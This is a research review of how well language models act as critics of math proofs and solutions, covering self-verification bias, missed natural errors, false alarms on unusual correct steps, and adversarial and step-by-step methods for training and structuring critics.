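In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models check proofs in a very simple logical language. A program can verify these proofs, so the labels don't depend on human judgment. One test has 300 proofs, half of them flawed. A theorem prover wrote 38 of the proofs, and the researchers planted errors in some of those. Four language models wrote the other 262, and any errors in those are the models' own. At least 112 of the 150 flawed proofs therefore contain errors that models made themselves.

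Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 97% of the proofs correctly, compared with 95% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Opus 4.5. When they also had to identify the first error and its type, they scored between 92% and 94%. The strongest models tended to miss errors more often than they raised false alarms. These scores mostly reflect natural errors, but they also include planted ones, so they don't show which kind the models found harder.

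The harder version of the test contains only planted errors. It has 50 proofs from a theorem prover, nine of which have a single planted error. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 69% of the proofs correctly, GPT-5.2 judged 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and GPT-5.4 48%. A critic that called every proof correct would have scored 82%.

GPT-5.2 scored 29 points lower on this test than on the mostly natural one, but that doesn't mean planted errors are harder to catch. This test's proofs are much longer, with a median of 823 lines instead of 29, and have many more nested assumptions. False alarms also account for much of the drop. GPT-5.4 judged about 26 proofs wrongly, and at most nine of those could be missed errors, so it must have rejected at least 17 of the 41 correct proofs.

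Arkoudas and Batzoglou also looked for signs that models are too lenient towards their own proofs. Two of the models that wrote proofs for the first test, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also checked each other's work:

| Checker | Accuracy on o3's proofs | Accuracy on Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 91% |

o3 did worse than Gemini on its own proofs but about as well as Gemini on Gemini's. This is what one would expect if o3 had trouble seeing its own errors, since Gemini found the two sets about equally easy. o3 was also 33 points more likely to accept a flawed proof if it had written the proof itself. The sample was small, though, and the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.066). Gemini was 10 points less likely to accept its own flawed proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that there is no compelling evidence of bias, which is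 fair, but a sample this small could easily miss a real one.

Detection was also inconsistent for the same type of error. GPT-5 correctly objected several times when a proof applied a logical rule and removed a double negation without saying so, but it accepted a step with the same mistake in another proof. Models also wrote proofs containing bad inferences that they rejected when shown them in isolation. A missed natural error therefore doesn't always mean that the critic lacks the knowledge to catch it.

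### Why natural errors can be more convincing

Reasoning models often check their work as they write, so the errors in their finished solutions are the ones that survived those checks. Planted errors haven't been through those checks. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". They found signs of self-checking in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

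If the critic is the same model as the solver, or a closely related one, it may miss an error for the same reason the solver did. Lu and colleagues tested this with models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Each model judged solutions from itself, from other models in its family and from models in other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

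Lu and colleagues also calculated how much a critic would help if the solver kept trying until the critic accepted a solution. The solver's accuracy would equal the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a critic accepts 90% of its correct solutions. If the critic accepts 30% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to about 82%. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones because it shares the solver's blind spots, accuracy rises only to about 69%.

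In their experiments, critics helped least when they judged their own solutions and most when they judged solutions from other model families. The benefit also shrank as the critic's and solver's solutions became more similar. But shared blind spots may not fully explain these results. A strong model's wrong answers come mostly from hard problems, while weaker models also fail easy ones, where any good critic can catch the mistake. A strong solver also has less room to improve.

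The same problem affects the results of He and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own chains of thought than on those of other models. R1's chains may be harder for every critic, because only 3.1% of R1's errors were calculation errors, which critics find easiest, compared with 17.9% for QwQ. The comparison between o3 and Gemini is less affected by this problem, because both models checked both sets of proofs, but it is much smaller.

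A critic may also trust a solution because it resembles the work of a strong model. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges of mathematical answers tended to favor stronger models' answers even when those were wrong. The researchers could also predict 70% to 75% of the judgments from simple features of the text, such as the parts of speech. This suggests that style influences the judges but doesn't prove it, since correct and incorrect answers may also differ in style. If style does influence them, it would most increase the chance of missing errors that strong models make themselves.

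Naik and colleagues found two common ways critics passed flawed proofs. Some repeated the flawed argument and approved it. Others filled in a missing justification themselves, as the judges in *LogicGraph* did. We would expect a critic that shares the solver's blind spot to repeat the flawed argument, but the critic could also have followed the text without checking it.

The critics could find many of these errors with the right prompts. Naik and colleagues used an automated search to write 12 specialized prompts for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In 137 of 140 flawed proofs, the model found the actual error with at least one of these prompts. The search had refined the prompts on those same proofs, so the result somewhat overstates how well they would work on new ones. The prompts also raised false alarms. In a larger test, the worst prompt flagged 37.3% of correct proofs.

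### How often correct answers hide natural flaws

Errors that models make themselves can also leave the final answer correct. Zheng and colleagues collected equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers and had experts check the reasoning in both. The table shows how many of the solutions with correct answers contained an error.

| Source of the problems | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
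|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| MATH (competitions) | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |

On the hardest problems, more than half of the solutions that reached the correct answer had a flaw in the reasoning. This share rose with problem difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model had a notably higher share than the others.

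These rates don't describe current models, because the solutions came from open models released by 2024. The experts counted missing justifications as errors, so some of the flaws may be gaps that a more lenient reader would accept. The counts leave out solutions the experts couldn't agree on.

Of the 2,221 flawed solutions in ProcessBench, 521, or nearly a quarter, still reach the correct final answer, which suggests that such flaws are common enough to matter on hard problems. The benchmark's scores combine these solutions with ones that have wrong answers, so a critic that mostly compares final answers could still do fairly well. Separate detection rates for the two groups would show how much critics rely on the final answer when the errors are ones models made themselves.

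## False alarms on correct but unusual steps

A critic can also fail by rejecting a correct solution that departs from the usual method. In a test on simple equations, three small reasoning models rejected no more than 8% of standard correct solutions but at least 75% of correct solutions with an unnecessary detour. No published study seems to have run such a test on the strongest models, so the evidence about them is indirect.

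### Three kinds of false alarm

Here is another correct solution to the coat problem: "Raising a price by 25% and then cutting it by 25% multiplies it by 1.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375, which is a fall of 6.25%. The coat loses 6.25% of 80, which is 5, so it costs 75." This solution never works out the raised price or the discount. A critic could wrongly reject it in at least three ways:

| False alarm | Example of the objection |
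|---|---|
| Mistaking unfamiliarity for error | "The solution must find the raised price first, so this method is invalid." |
| Pedantry about an unstated convention | "The solution doesn't state that the prices are in dollars." |
| Inventing a gap | "The solution never explains where 6.25% comes from." |

A critic raises false alarms on unfamiliar steps when it compares them with the steps it expected instead of checking whether they follow. A critic that solves the problem first is especially at risk, because it has one specific solution in mind. *RefGrader* (2025), which tests models as graders of competition proofs, describes a related difficulty: a model that can solve a problem one way may still be unable to give fair partial credit to an attempt that takes another approach.

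The other two kinds of false alarm, pedantic objections and invented gaps, don't depend on the method. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports both in critics that rejected valid research proofs. Some systems sort a critic's objections. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), for example, a second round of checks labels each proposed error as substantial, minor or not real. A pedantic objection would count as minor, but an invented gap and an objection to a valid, unfamiliar step would both count as not real, so these labels can't show how often unfamiliarity causes false alarms.

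It is often unclear whether an unusual step caused a false alarm. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a critic rejected two valid solutions that used the same kind of argument several times, because they didn't spell out the analogy. The critic may have been pedantic. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an automatic grader gave scores near zero to solutions that began with a failed attempt and then started again with a correct proof, while human graders marked only the final argument. The automatic grader was reacting to an unusual layout more than to an unusual step.

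Researchers can isolate the effect of unfamiliarity by giving a critic two correct solutions to the same problem, one standard and one unusual. A critic that merely tends to flag trivial issues or nonexistent gaps should flag both solutions about equally often.

### A test with linear equations

Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, made this comparison with equations of the form ax + b = cx + d. A program wrote a standard solution to each equation and an altered one with a valid detour. It also wrote flawed versions of both. Some had one mistake that led to a wrong final answer. Others had the same kind of mistake, but the program put the correct answer back at the end. The table shows their example, 4x + 7 = 2x - 5.

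| Step | Standard, correct | Altered, correct | Altered, wrong answer | Altered, correct answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4x + 7 = 2x - 5 | 4x + 7 = 2x - 5 | 4x + 7 = 2x - 5 | 4x + 7 = 2x - 5 |
| 1 | 2x + 7 = -5 | 8x + 14 = 4x - 10 | 8x + 14 = 4x - 10 | 8x + 14 = 4x - 10 |
| 2 | 2x = -12 | 4x = -24 | 4x = -22 | 4x = -22 |
| 3 | x = -6 | x = -6 | x = -5.5 | x = -6 |

The detour here is doubling both sides in step 1, which is pointless but valid because equal quantities stay equal when doubled. Subtracting 4x and 14 from both sides then gives 4x = -24, so x = -6. A critic should accept the solution in the second column and name step 2 as the first error in the last two columns. A critic that marks the doubling as an error would name step 1.

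The detours fell into six families. Four never change the equation's solution: adding the same term to both sides, moving terms to the right-hand side, and multiplying or dividing both sides by a nonzero constant. The other two, multiplying both sides by an expression containing x and squaring both sides, can introduce false solutions. For example, squaring both sides of 4x + 7 = 2x - 5 gives a quadratic equation with solutions -6 and -1/3, but only -6 solves the original equation. A solution that used either of these detours counted as correct only if it included a check of every candidate in the original equation. A program using exact arithmetic checked all the labels, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of how a solution should look.

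Each critic had to decide whether the final answer was correct and whether every step was valid, and to name the first wrong step, if any. The test had 1,080 standard solutions and 1,080 altered ones. A third of each set was correct, a third had a wrong answer, and a third had a flaw but a correct answer. The table shows how the critics judged the steps, with detection averaged over the two kinds of flawed solution.

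| Critic | False alarms: standard | False alarms: altered | Detection: standard | Detection: altered | Net: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 75.6% | 98.2% | 71.9% | -3.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% | 82.8% | 71.0% | -12.9 points |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% | 98.1% | 87.8% | 2.5 points |

On the altered solutions, all three models rejected correct work about as often as flawed work, so a rejection was almost no evidence of an error. On the standard solutions, their net discrimination was 77 to 97 points.

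The detection rates for altered solutions also overstate how well the models find errors. Phi-4-Reasoning rejected 91% of the altered solutions that had a wrong answer but located the error in only 23%. Across all the altered solutions, flawed and correct, the three models located the error, or correctly reported none, in only 14% to 24% of cases, compared with 86% to 98% for standard solutions. Mazdarani and Toxtli suggest that the models often treat the first unfamiliar step as the error. That would explain the pattern, since a critic that flags the doubling in step 1 rejects the flawed solution for the wrong reason. But the paper doesn't report how often the models named the detour as the error.

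The detours even affected judgments of the final answer, which a critic can check without reading the steps. In the example, substituting -6 makes both sides equal to -17. Phi-4-Reasoning correctly judged the final answer for only 56% of the correct altered solutions, compared with 92% of the standard ones. Odd-looking reasoning seemed to make it doubt correct answers, which is the reverse of the VAIR experiments, where a correct answer seemed to make critics excuse bad reasoning.

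### How far to trust the result

Some of these false alarms may not be real rejections, because the critics had to answer in a strict format and malformed responses counted as wrong. Mazdarani and Toxtli don't report how many responses were malformed, but their other results set a limit. If a malformed response counts as wrong on all three questions, the share of malformed responses can't be larger than the share of wrong judgments about the final answer. For Qwen3-14B, that share was 9.7% on the correct altered solutions, so the model must have actually rejected at least 74% of those solutions. The same calculation gives at least 48% for GPT-OSS and 42% for Phi-4-Reasoning. These minimum rates are still far above the false alarm rates for standard solutions.

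The figure for Phi-4-Reasoning is the least certain. Mazdarani and Toxtli ran the untrained models without random sampling. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) avoided this setting for Phi-4-Reasoning in *SLMJury*, a study of small models as critics, because they considered the model's output invalid under it. The setting evidently worked on the standard solutions, but it may have failed more often on the altered ones.

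The two riskier detours can't explain the result either, because they made up only a third of the altered solutions. It's reasonable to be suspicious when someone squares both sides of an equation, even if they check the candidates afterwards. But even if GPT-OSS had failed on every solution with a riskier detour, it must also have failed on 63% of those with harmless ones.

A better objection is that the altered solutions may differ from the standard ones in ways other than the detour. In the example, the standard solution subtracts 2x in one step and 7 in the next, while the altered solution does both subtractions at once. A critic might reject the altered version because of the missing line rather than the detour. Separate results for each family of detour, or a comparison with standard solutions that skip the same number of lines, would help distinguish these explanations.

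The algebra is also artificial, since hardly anyone would double both sides of this equation. "Unusual" here means needlessly long, but in practice people care more about unusual steps that are clever, such as a geometric argument for a fact that most textbooks prove with algebra. Critics might do worse on those because they are much harder to check than a doubling. They might also do better, because a clever step has an obvious purpose, while a pointless one may look like a mistake.

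Finally, the models are small. GPT-OSS has 20 billion parameters and the other two have about 14 billion. A stronger critic should be able to recompute a doubled equation easily. The test shows that a reasoning model can be almost perfect on standard solutions and useless on equally correct variants, but not that the best critics have this problem.

### Training critics to accept detours

Mazdarani and Toxtli also tried to fix the problem with two training methods. In the first, they fine-tuned each model on 27,000 solutions, two-thirds of them altered. In the second, they used 4,000 examples with explanations that Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten, and kept only those where the new explanation agreed with the correct labels.

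| Critic | Training | False alarms: altered | Detection: altered | Net: altered | Net: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | None | 75.6% | 71.9% | -3.7 | 96.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Fine-tuned | 76.9% | 92.5% | 15.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Gemini's explanations | 5.3% | 68.1% | 62.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 83.9% | 71.0% | -12.9 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuned | 42.5% | 88.1% | 45.6 | 42.1 |
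| Qwen3-14B | Gemini's explanations | 14.4% | 20.0% | 5.6 | 27.8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | None | 85.3% | 87.8% | 2.5 | 90.3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Fine-tuned | 2.5% | 42.8% | 40.3 | 59.3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Gemini's explanations | 6.4% | 98.3% | 91.9 | 96.8 |

The best result came from Phi-4-Reasoning with Gemini's explanations. It accepted nearly all the valid detours, still caught nearly all the errors, and improved slightly on standard solutions. The same explanations cut Qwen3-14B's false alarms by 69 points, but they made it accept almost everything, and it missed four out of five flawed solutions. After ordinary fine-tuning, Phi-4-Reasoning also raised almost no false alarms, but it missed more than half of the errors.

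The effect on GPT-OSS is harder to judge. Gemini's explanations slightly lowered the model's detection rate, but many of its earlier detections probably came from flagging the detour. After training, it named the right step in 45% of the altered solutions with a wrong answer, up from 23%. However, it rejected 57% of the flawed solutions with a correct answer, down from 72%.

Fine-tuning on detours could also cause false alarms on ordinary work. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B rejected 51% of the standard correct solutions, up from 6%.

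The researchers then had each model judge every solution seven times and took the majority answer to each question. Voting cut the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B's false alarms on altered solutions from 42.5% to 26.7%, raised its detection rate slightly, and raised its accuracy at finding the first error from 45% to 82%. The fine-tuned Phi-4-Reasoning, however, accepted every solution in both test sets, correct or flawed.

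A test with only correct solutions would have given this last critic a perfect score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes the general point that testing whether a judge ignores harmless changes can't distinguish a good judge from an insensitive one.

The voting results for untrained models are hard to interpret because they contradict each other. With voting, GPT-OSS judged only 18.6% of the correct altered solutions to be valid, but for 95.8% of them it reported that no step was wrong. The other two models showed the same contradiction. It can arise when four of seven votes are for "invalid" but are split over which step is wrong, so "no error" gets the most votes on that question with three. That would have to happen in about three-quarters of the solutions, which seems unlikely. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting can make a model's bad habits more stable, but faults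 in how the votes were collected or combined could also explain these numbers.

All the training results come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance. The test also used the same six families of detour as the training data, so the improved models may have learned to accept those families without learning to check unfamiliar steps in general. Training on five families and testing on the sixth would help settle this.

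### What is known about stronger critics

The closest evidence about leading models comes from Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*. They collected 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems, had experts check them, and then asked a range of critics whether each proof was valid.

| Critic | False alarms | Detection | Net discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.1% | 73.3% | 52.2 points |
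| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 48.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 43.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 34.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 65.0% | 31.9 points |

Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness. GPT-5.5 often treated conventional omissions, harmless choices of notation and equivalent formulations as serious errors. Objecting to the first two is pedantic, while objecting to an equivalent formulation is closer to what Mazdarani and Toxtli found. However, Kong and colleagues don't count objections to equivalent formulations separately or compare usual proofs with unusual ones.

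Unfamiliar steps therefore explain at most part of GPT-5.5's 21% false alarm rate. That rate may also be higher than on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues favored proofs that a smaller critic had judged inconsistently. On a subset of 91 proofs for doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5 accepted 53% of the valid proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96%. But Opus also accepted more of the flawed proofs, so its low false alarm rate reflects leniency as well as skill.

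Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, found similar differences between families of models. They asked critics to identify science and mathematics solutions that reached the correct answer through a shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. On the same 300 solutions, GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 25.8%. Gemini and Claude agreed on 92.5% of the solutions. When the researchers tightened the rules, GPT-5.2 flagged 73% of the solutions in their development set and agreed poorly with human experts.

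Looking for shortcuts is a different task from looking for wrong steps, but GPT-5.2 was also the strictest critic in the table above. Replacing one critic with another may therefore change the false alarm rate a great deal, even with the same prompt.

Some of the false alarms in the shortcut study occurred because critics judged methods by their appearance. They flagged complete case-by-case arguments as brute-force searches, and standard approximations as attempts to replace the problem with an easier one. Ren and colleagues had defined a shortcut by its role in the solution so that a method wouldn't count as one just for differing from the reference solution. Their final panel of critics still flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered honest.

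The paper also tested an ordinary step checker on solutions with correct answers, and it flagged 53.0% of the 117 honest solutions for local slips. "Honest" only means that the solution took no shortcut, and the paper doesn't report whether the slips were real, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The slips could well have been real, since experts found flaws in about half of the correct-answer solutions to ProcessBench's hardest problems.

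The evidence from ordinary solutions is more reassuring. Laddha and colleagues found that 60% to 65% of their three best critics' errors were false acceptances, even though most solutions in at least one dataset were correct, which gave the critics more chances there to reject good work than to accept bad work. Some false rejections involved correct competition solutions with uncommon notation or non-standard derivations, but Laddha and colleagues call these occasional and don't count them.

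Qwen3-14B, one of those critics, rejected 84% of the valid detours in the equation test. In *SLMJury*, its verdicts on competition problems matched the answer key 94% of the time. The two results are compatible because Laddha and colleagues showed the critic a reference solution or answer and told it to focus on the final answer. A critic that only has to compare answers is unlikely to reject a solution over an unusual step.

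Some critics are more likely to reject a correct response than to accept an incorrect one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on automatic verifiers, cites a test in which the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Strict instructions can also backfire, as they did with the olympiad proofs. When Laddha and colleagues gave Phi-4-mini a "strict" persona and let it reason at length, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% because it began treating correct answers as doubtful. The same persona changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

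### What false alarms on unusual work cost

False alarms do more damage when they fall mainly on unusual solutions than when they are spread evenly. Suppose a model writes 100 correct solutions, 90 standard and 10 unusual, and a developer keeps only those that a critic accepts. With GPT-OSS's false alarm rates from the equation test, the critic would accept about 88 of the standard solutions but only 2 or 3 of the unusual ones. Unusual solutions would make up less than 3% of the solutions kept, down from 10% of those written. The developer might not notice this loss, because the critic's overall false alarm rate would be only 9%.

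If the developer then trained a model on the surviving solutions, the training data would contain few examples of original methods. If the critic's verdicts served as rewards, training would discourage departures from the standard method, even ones that work. Mazdarani and Toxtli warn that a critic that rewards only familiar methods may suppress other correct reasoning, but they didn't test this. The effect would be most harmful in research, where the standard method may already have failed.

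A false alarm can also cause a new error. A student told that a valid step is wrong may abandon a method they had understood. A model revising its work in response to a critic may rewrite a correct step and leave the real mistake in place.

False alarms harm users mainly by making them trust the critic's flags less, especially when errors are rare and most flags are wrong. If false alarms fall mainly on unusual steps, users may learn to dismiss flags on those steps in particular. People also find those steps the hardest to check themselves, so users who dismiss the flags could miss real errors.

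Developers can easily miss this problem if they test a critic only on standard solutions. In an example from outside mathematics, *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 programs that a model had written to check the work of AI agents, all of which had rejected valid work. For eight of them, the model had included correct examples that passed, but only of a kind that the program already allowed. The three critics in the equation test would also have looked reliable if Mazdarani and Toxtli had used only standard solutions.

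## What makes critics more robust, and at what cost

Warnings in the prompt, fine-tuning on valid detours and majority voting all gave uneven results, often reducing missed errors while adding false alarms, or the reverse. In more elaborate attempts, researchers trained critics against a model that invents errors, made critics justify every step, checked the critics' objections and amplified a signal inside the critic. Most of these methods helped, but few studies report detection and false alarms separately. In those that do, adversarial training mainly reduced false alarms, while strict step-by-step checking mainly caught more errors.

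### Training against a model that plants errors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B against each other. One copy, the "sneaky generator", turns correct steps into errors, and the other is the critic. Each round works like this:

1. A solver model writes a correct solution, and the researchers pick one of its steps at random.
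2. The generator chooses one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrites the step.
3. The solver finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The rewrite counts as a real error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one.
4. The critic reads the problem and the solution up to the rewritten step, then judges that step. If it catches the error, it earns +1 and the generator earns -1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.
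5. Both models train on the results. Correct steps make up part of the critic's training data, so it can't win by flagging everything.

The test in step 3 replaces human labels and is strict. Only 21.5% of the first generator's rewrites made the solver fail, rising to 33.6% after training. But like other tests based on how often a model can finish a solution, it misses flaws that don't change the final answer, so the critic gets no practice on them. It could also count a valid but unusual step as an error if the solver didn't know how to continue from it. And a score of 0% is weak evidence of an error if the solver makes few attempts. A solver that succeeds from a given step 30% of the time would still fail all four of its attempts about a quarter of the time.

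Chen and colleagues tested the critic on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. On steps from ProcessBench, its accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7%, compared with 75.2% for a reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They report separate rates for two other sources:

| Source of the steps | Critic | Detection | False alarms | Net discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before the game | 74.2% | 32.2% | 42.0 points |
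| PRM800K | After round 1 | 86.1% | 40.6% | 45.5 points |
| PRM800K | After round 2 | 76.9% | 25.2% | 51.7 points |
| DeltaBench | Before the game | 64.0% | 54.1% | 9.9 points |
| DeltaBench | After round 1 | 49.3% | 31.6% | 17.7 points |
| DeltaBench | After round 2 | 52.8% | 31.8% | 21.0 points |

The game improved net discrimination on both, mostly by reducing false alarms. On DeltaBench's long chains of thought, detection fell by 11 points, and the critic still missed almost half of the errors. The improvement in net discrimination there is encouraging, though, because the critic had trained only on short solutions from ordinary models.

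The generator and critic also need to be evenly matched. After the first round, the generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got the final 77.7% by having the generator play the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

The trained critic can also guide a solver by rejecting steps as the solver writes them. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 78.0% to 83.0%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 92.3% on the same set but fell from 53.8% to 52.6% on the harder AIME 2024 exam.

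### A two-player game for process reward models

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, applied the same idea to a process reward model. Both players start as Llama-3.1-8B. The generator rewrites a step from a reference solution, and the reward model accepts or rejects the result. A program labels the rewritten step by comparing it with the original, using text similarity, symbolic algebra and numerical checks. The rewards are:

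| Rewritten step | Reward model accepts it | Reward model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Generator +1, reward model -1 | Generator 0, reward model +1 |
| Still correct | Generator -1, reward model +1 | Generator -1, reward model -1 |

The two rewards don't always add up to the same total, so this is a general-sum game, in which one player's gain isn't always the other's loss. Each player tries to maximize a utility:

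utility = expected reward - τ × KL(current policy, starting policy) + c × entropy(current policy)

A policy is the player's set of probabilities for its possible actions. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from where it started, and the entropy term measures how varied the player's choices are. The weights on these terms, τ and c, are both 0.01. The two terms keep training stable and discourage the generator from repeating a single trick. Without the entropy term, a solver guided by the reward model was about 4 points less accurate.

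At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can raise its utility by changing only its own policy. Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has at least one, and that a suitable training method converges to it under certain mathematical conditions. But they say in a footnote that they don't claim to find the equilibrium in practice, because the existence proof covers policies in general, not the weights of a particular neural network.

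An equilibrium also wouldn't guarantee a good critic. Without the two extra terms, the generator always scores higher for a wrong step (at least 0) than for a correct one (−1), so its best strategy is to produce only wrong steps. A reward model given only the generator's steps could then do perfectly by rejecting everything. Juneja and colleagues avoid this by taking half of the reward model's training examples from correct reference solutions. That should limit false alarms on standard steps, but it gives the model few examples of valid steps that no reference solution contains.

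*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a game that balances catching wrong answers against accepting correct ones. One player writes convincing proofs of a solver's answers, another writes convincing proofs of wrong answers, and the verifier has to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. At equilibrium, again assuming ideal players, the verifier is both sound (it rejects proofs of wrong answers) and complete (it accepts proofs of correct ones).

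Juneja and colleagues mainly measure how well a solver does when the reward model guides its choice of steps. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best earlier method, ReST-MCTS, but a simple average of their results across four solvers and five problem sets gives 2.3 points. The largest gain was about 5 points, on OlympiadBench. On MATH500, which resembles the training problems, accuracy was slightly lower than with ReST-MCTS.

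Solver accuracy is an indirect measure of a critic. A reward model that often rejects good steps can still help a solver that has several tries at each step, so false alarms may not lower solver accuracy. The paper also compares the reward model with human labels from PRM800K. The reward model has the highest precision and detection rate of the methods tested, but the paper doesn't report false alarm rates.

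### Errors the generator never writes

The gains on unfamiliar problems suggest that adversarial training teaches models more than how to recognize a fixed set of errors. In one chemistry problem, the reward model caught a missing conversion from centimeters to meters, although it had trained only on mathematics.

But new problems can contain familiar errors, and the reward model had trouble when a solution applied a theorem without checking its conditions, an error its generator rarely made. One solution had to show that, for positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 3, the sum of a/(1 + a²), b/(1 + b²) and c/(1 + c²) is at most 3/2. It used Jensen's inequality, which requires x/(1 + x²) to be concave, or curved downwards, over the whole range. The function is concave only up to √3, or about 1.73, and the numbers can be almost as large as 3. The reward model accepted the step. The conclusion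 is true, so this is also an answer-preserving flaw.

Juneja and colleagues suggest that the generator struggled to write such errors, possibly because it was too small. This is consistent with their finding that enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the reward model. To test this explanation, they could leave one type of error out of training and measure how often the reward model catches it, but neither they nor Chen and colleagues report such a test.

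A critic's performance can also change when the models it checks change. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the solutions got stronger. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A critic trained to check one model's solutions may therefore need retraining to check those of newer models.

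### Making the critic justify every step

A critic that reads a whole proof at once can accept a false statement because it sounds like a known theorem. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) presents a checker that must write out the justification for each step. The checker uses GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The checker first splits the proof into small deductions and marks each one "open". For each deduction, it then lists the facts taken from earlier in the proof, the theorems brought in from outside and the routine background rules. It must state the exact version of every outside theorem and give a proof or a source for it. The checker marks a deduction "verified" only when everything listed has support, and "flawed" only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference.

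A step marked as flawed then goes through a confirmation stage. Using a separate prompt, the checker looks up the relevant definitions and conditions and decides whether the recorded problem really makes the step invalid. If the problem is only one of wording or an unstated convention, the step goes back to "open". The checker accepts a proof when every step is verified, and rejects it when a flaw is confirmed or after five rounds in a row without progress.

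Sun tested the checker on 21 proofs of research-level problems, nearly all written by AI systems for a public challenge called FirstProof. Experts had found 11 of them valid and 10 invalid. A checker got credit for an invalid proof only if it rejected the proof and named a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Checker | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Net discrimination |
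|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.7 | 2.7 | 52 points |
| Codex, whole proof, told to be strict | 8.0 | 3.7 | 47 points |
| Codex, one sentence at a time | 9.0 | 2.0 | 72 points |
| Structured checker | 10.0 | 3.0 | 73 points |

The structured checker was the only one to catch every invalid proof. One proof that the other three checkers accepted relied on a false theorem about covering spaces. For finite shapes, a double cover has twice the Euler characteristic of the original. The proof confidently claimed that a version of this rule also held for the infinite spaces in the problem. Requiring a checker to state the theorem exactly and find support for it exposes this kind of error.

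The table gives much less evidence that the rest of the structure helps. Reading one sentence at a time did almost as well overall, with one more missed error and one fewer false alarm, so most of the improvement over the whole-proof prompts may come from checking small pieces separately.

The confirmation stage didn't prevent all false alarms either. In two of the three valid proofs that the checker rejected, it objected to dividing by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero, although experts take them to be positive. In the third, it didn't assume that a certain group was linear, as specialists do by convention. When Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions, the checker accepted that proof. The rule about five rounds without progress may also cause false alarms, because it rejects proofs in which the checker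 has found no error.

With only 21 proofs, the true rates could be very different from the measured ones. At 95% confidence, a checker that catches all 10 invalid proofs could have a true detection rate as low as 69%, and one that rejects 3 of 11 valid proofs could have a true false alarm rate anywhere from 6% to 61%. Repeating each test three times doesn't narrow these ranges much, because the proofs stay the same.

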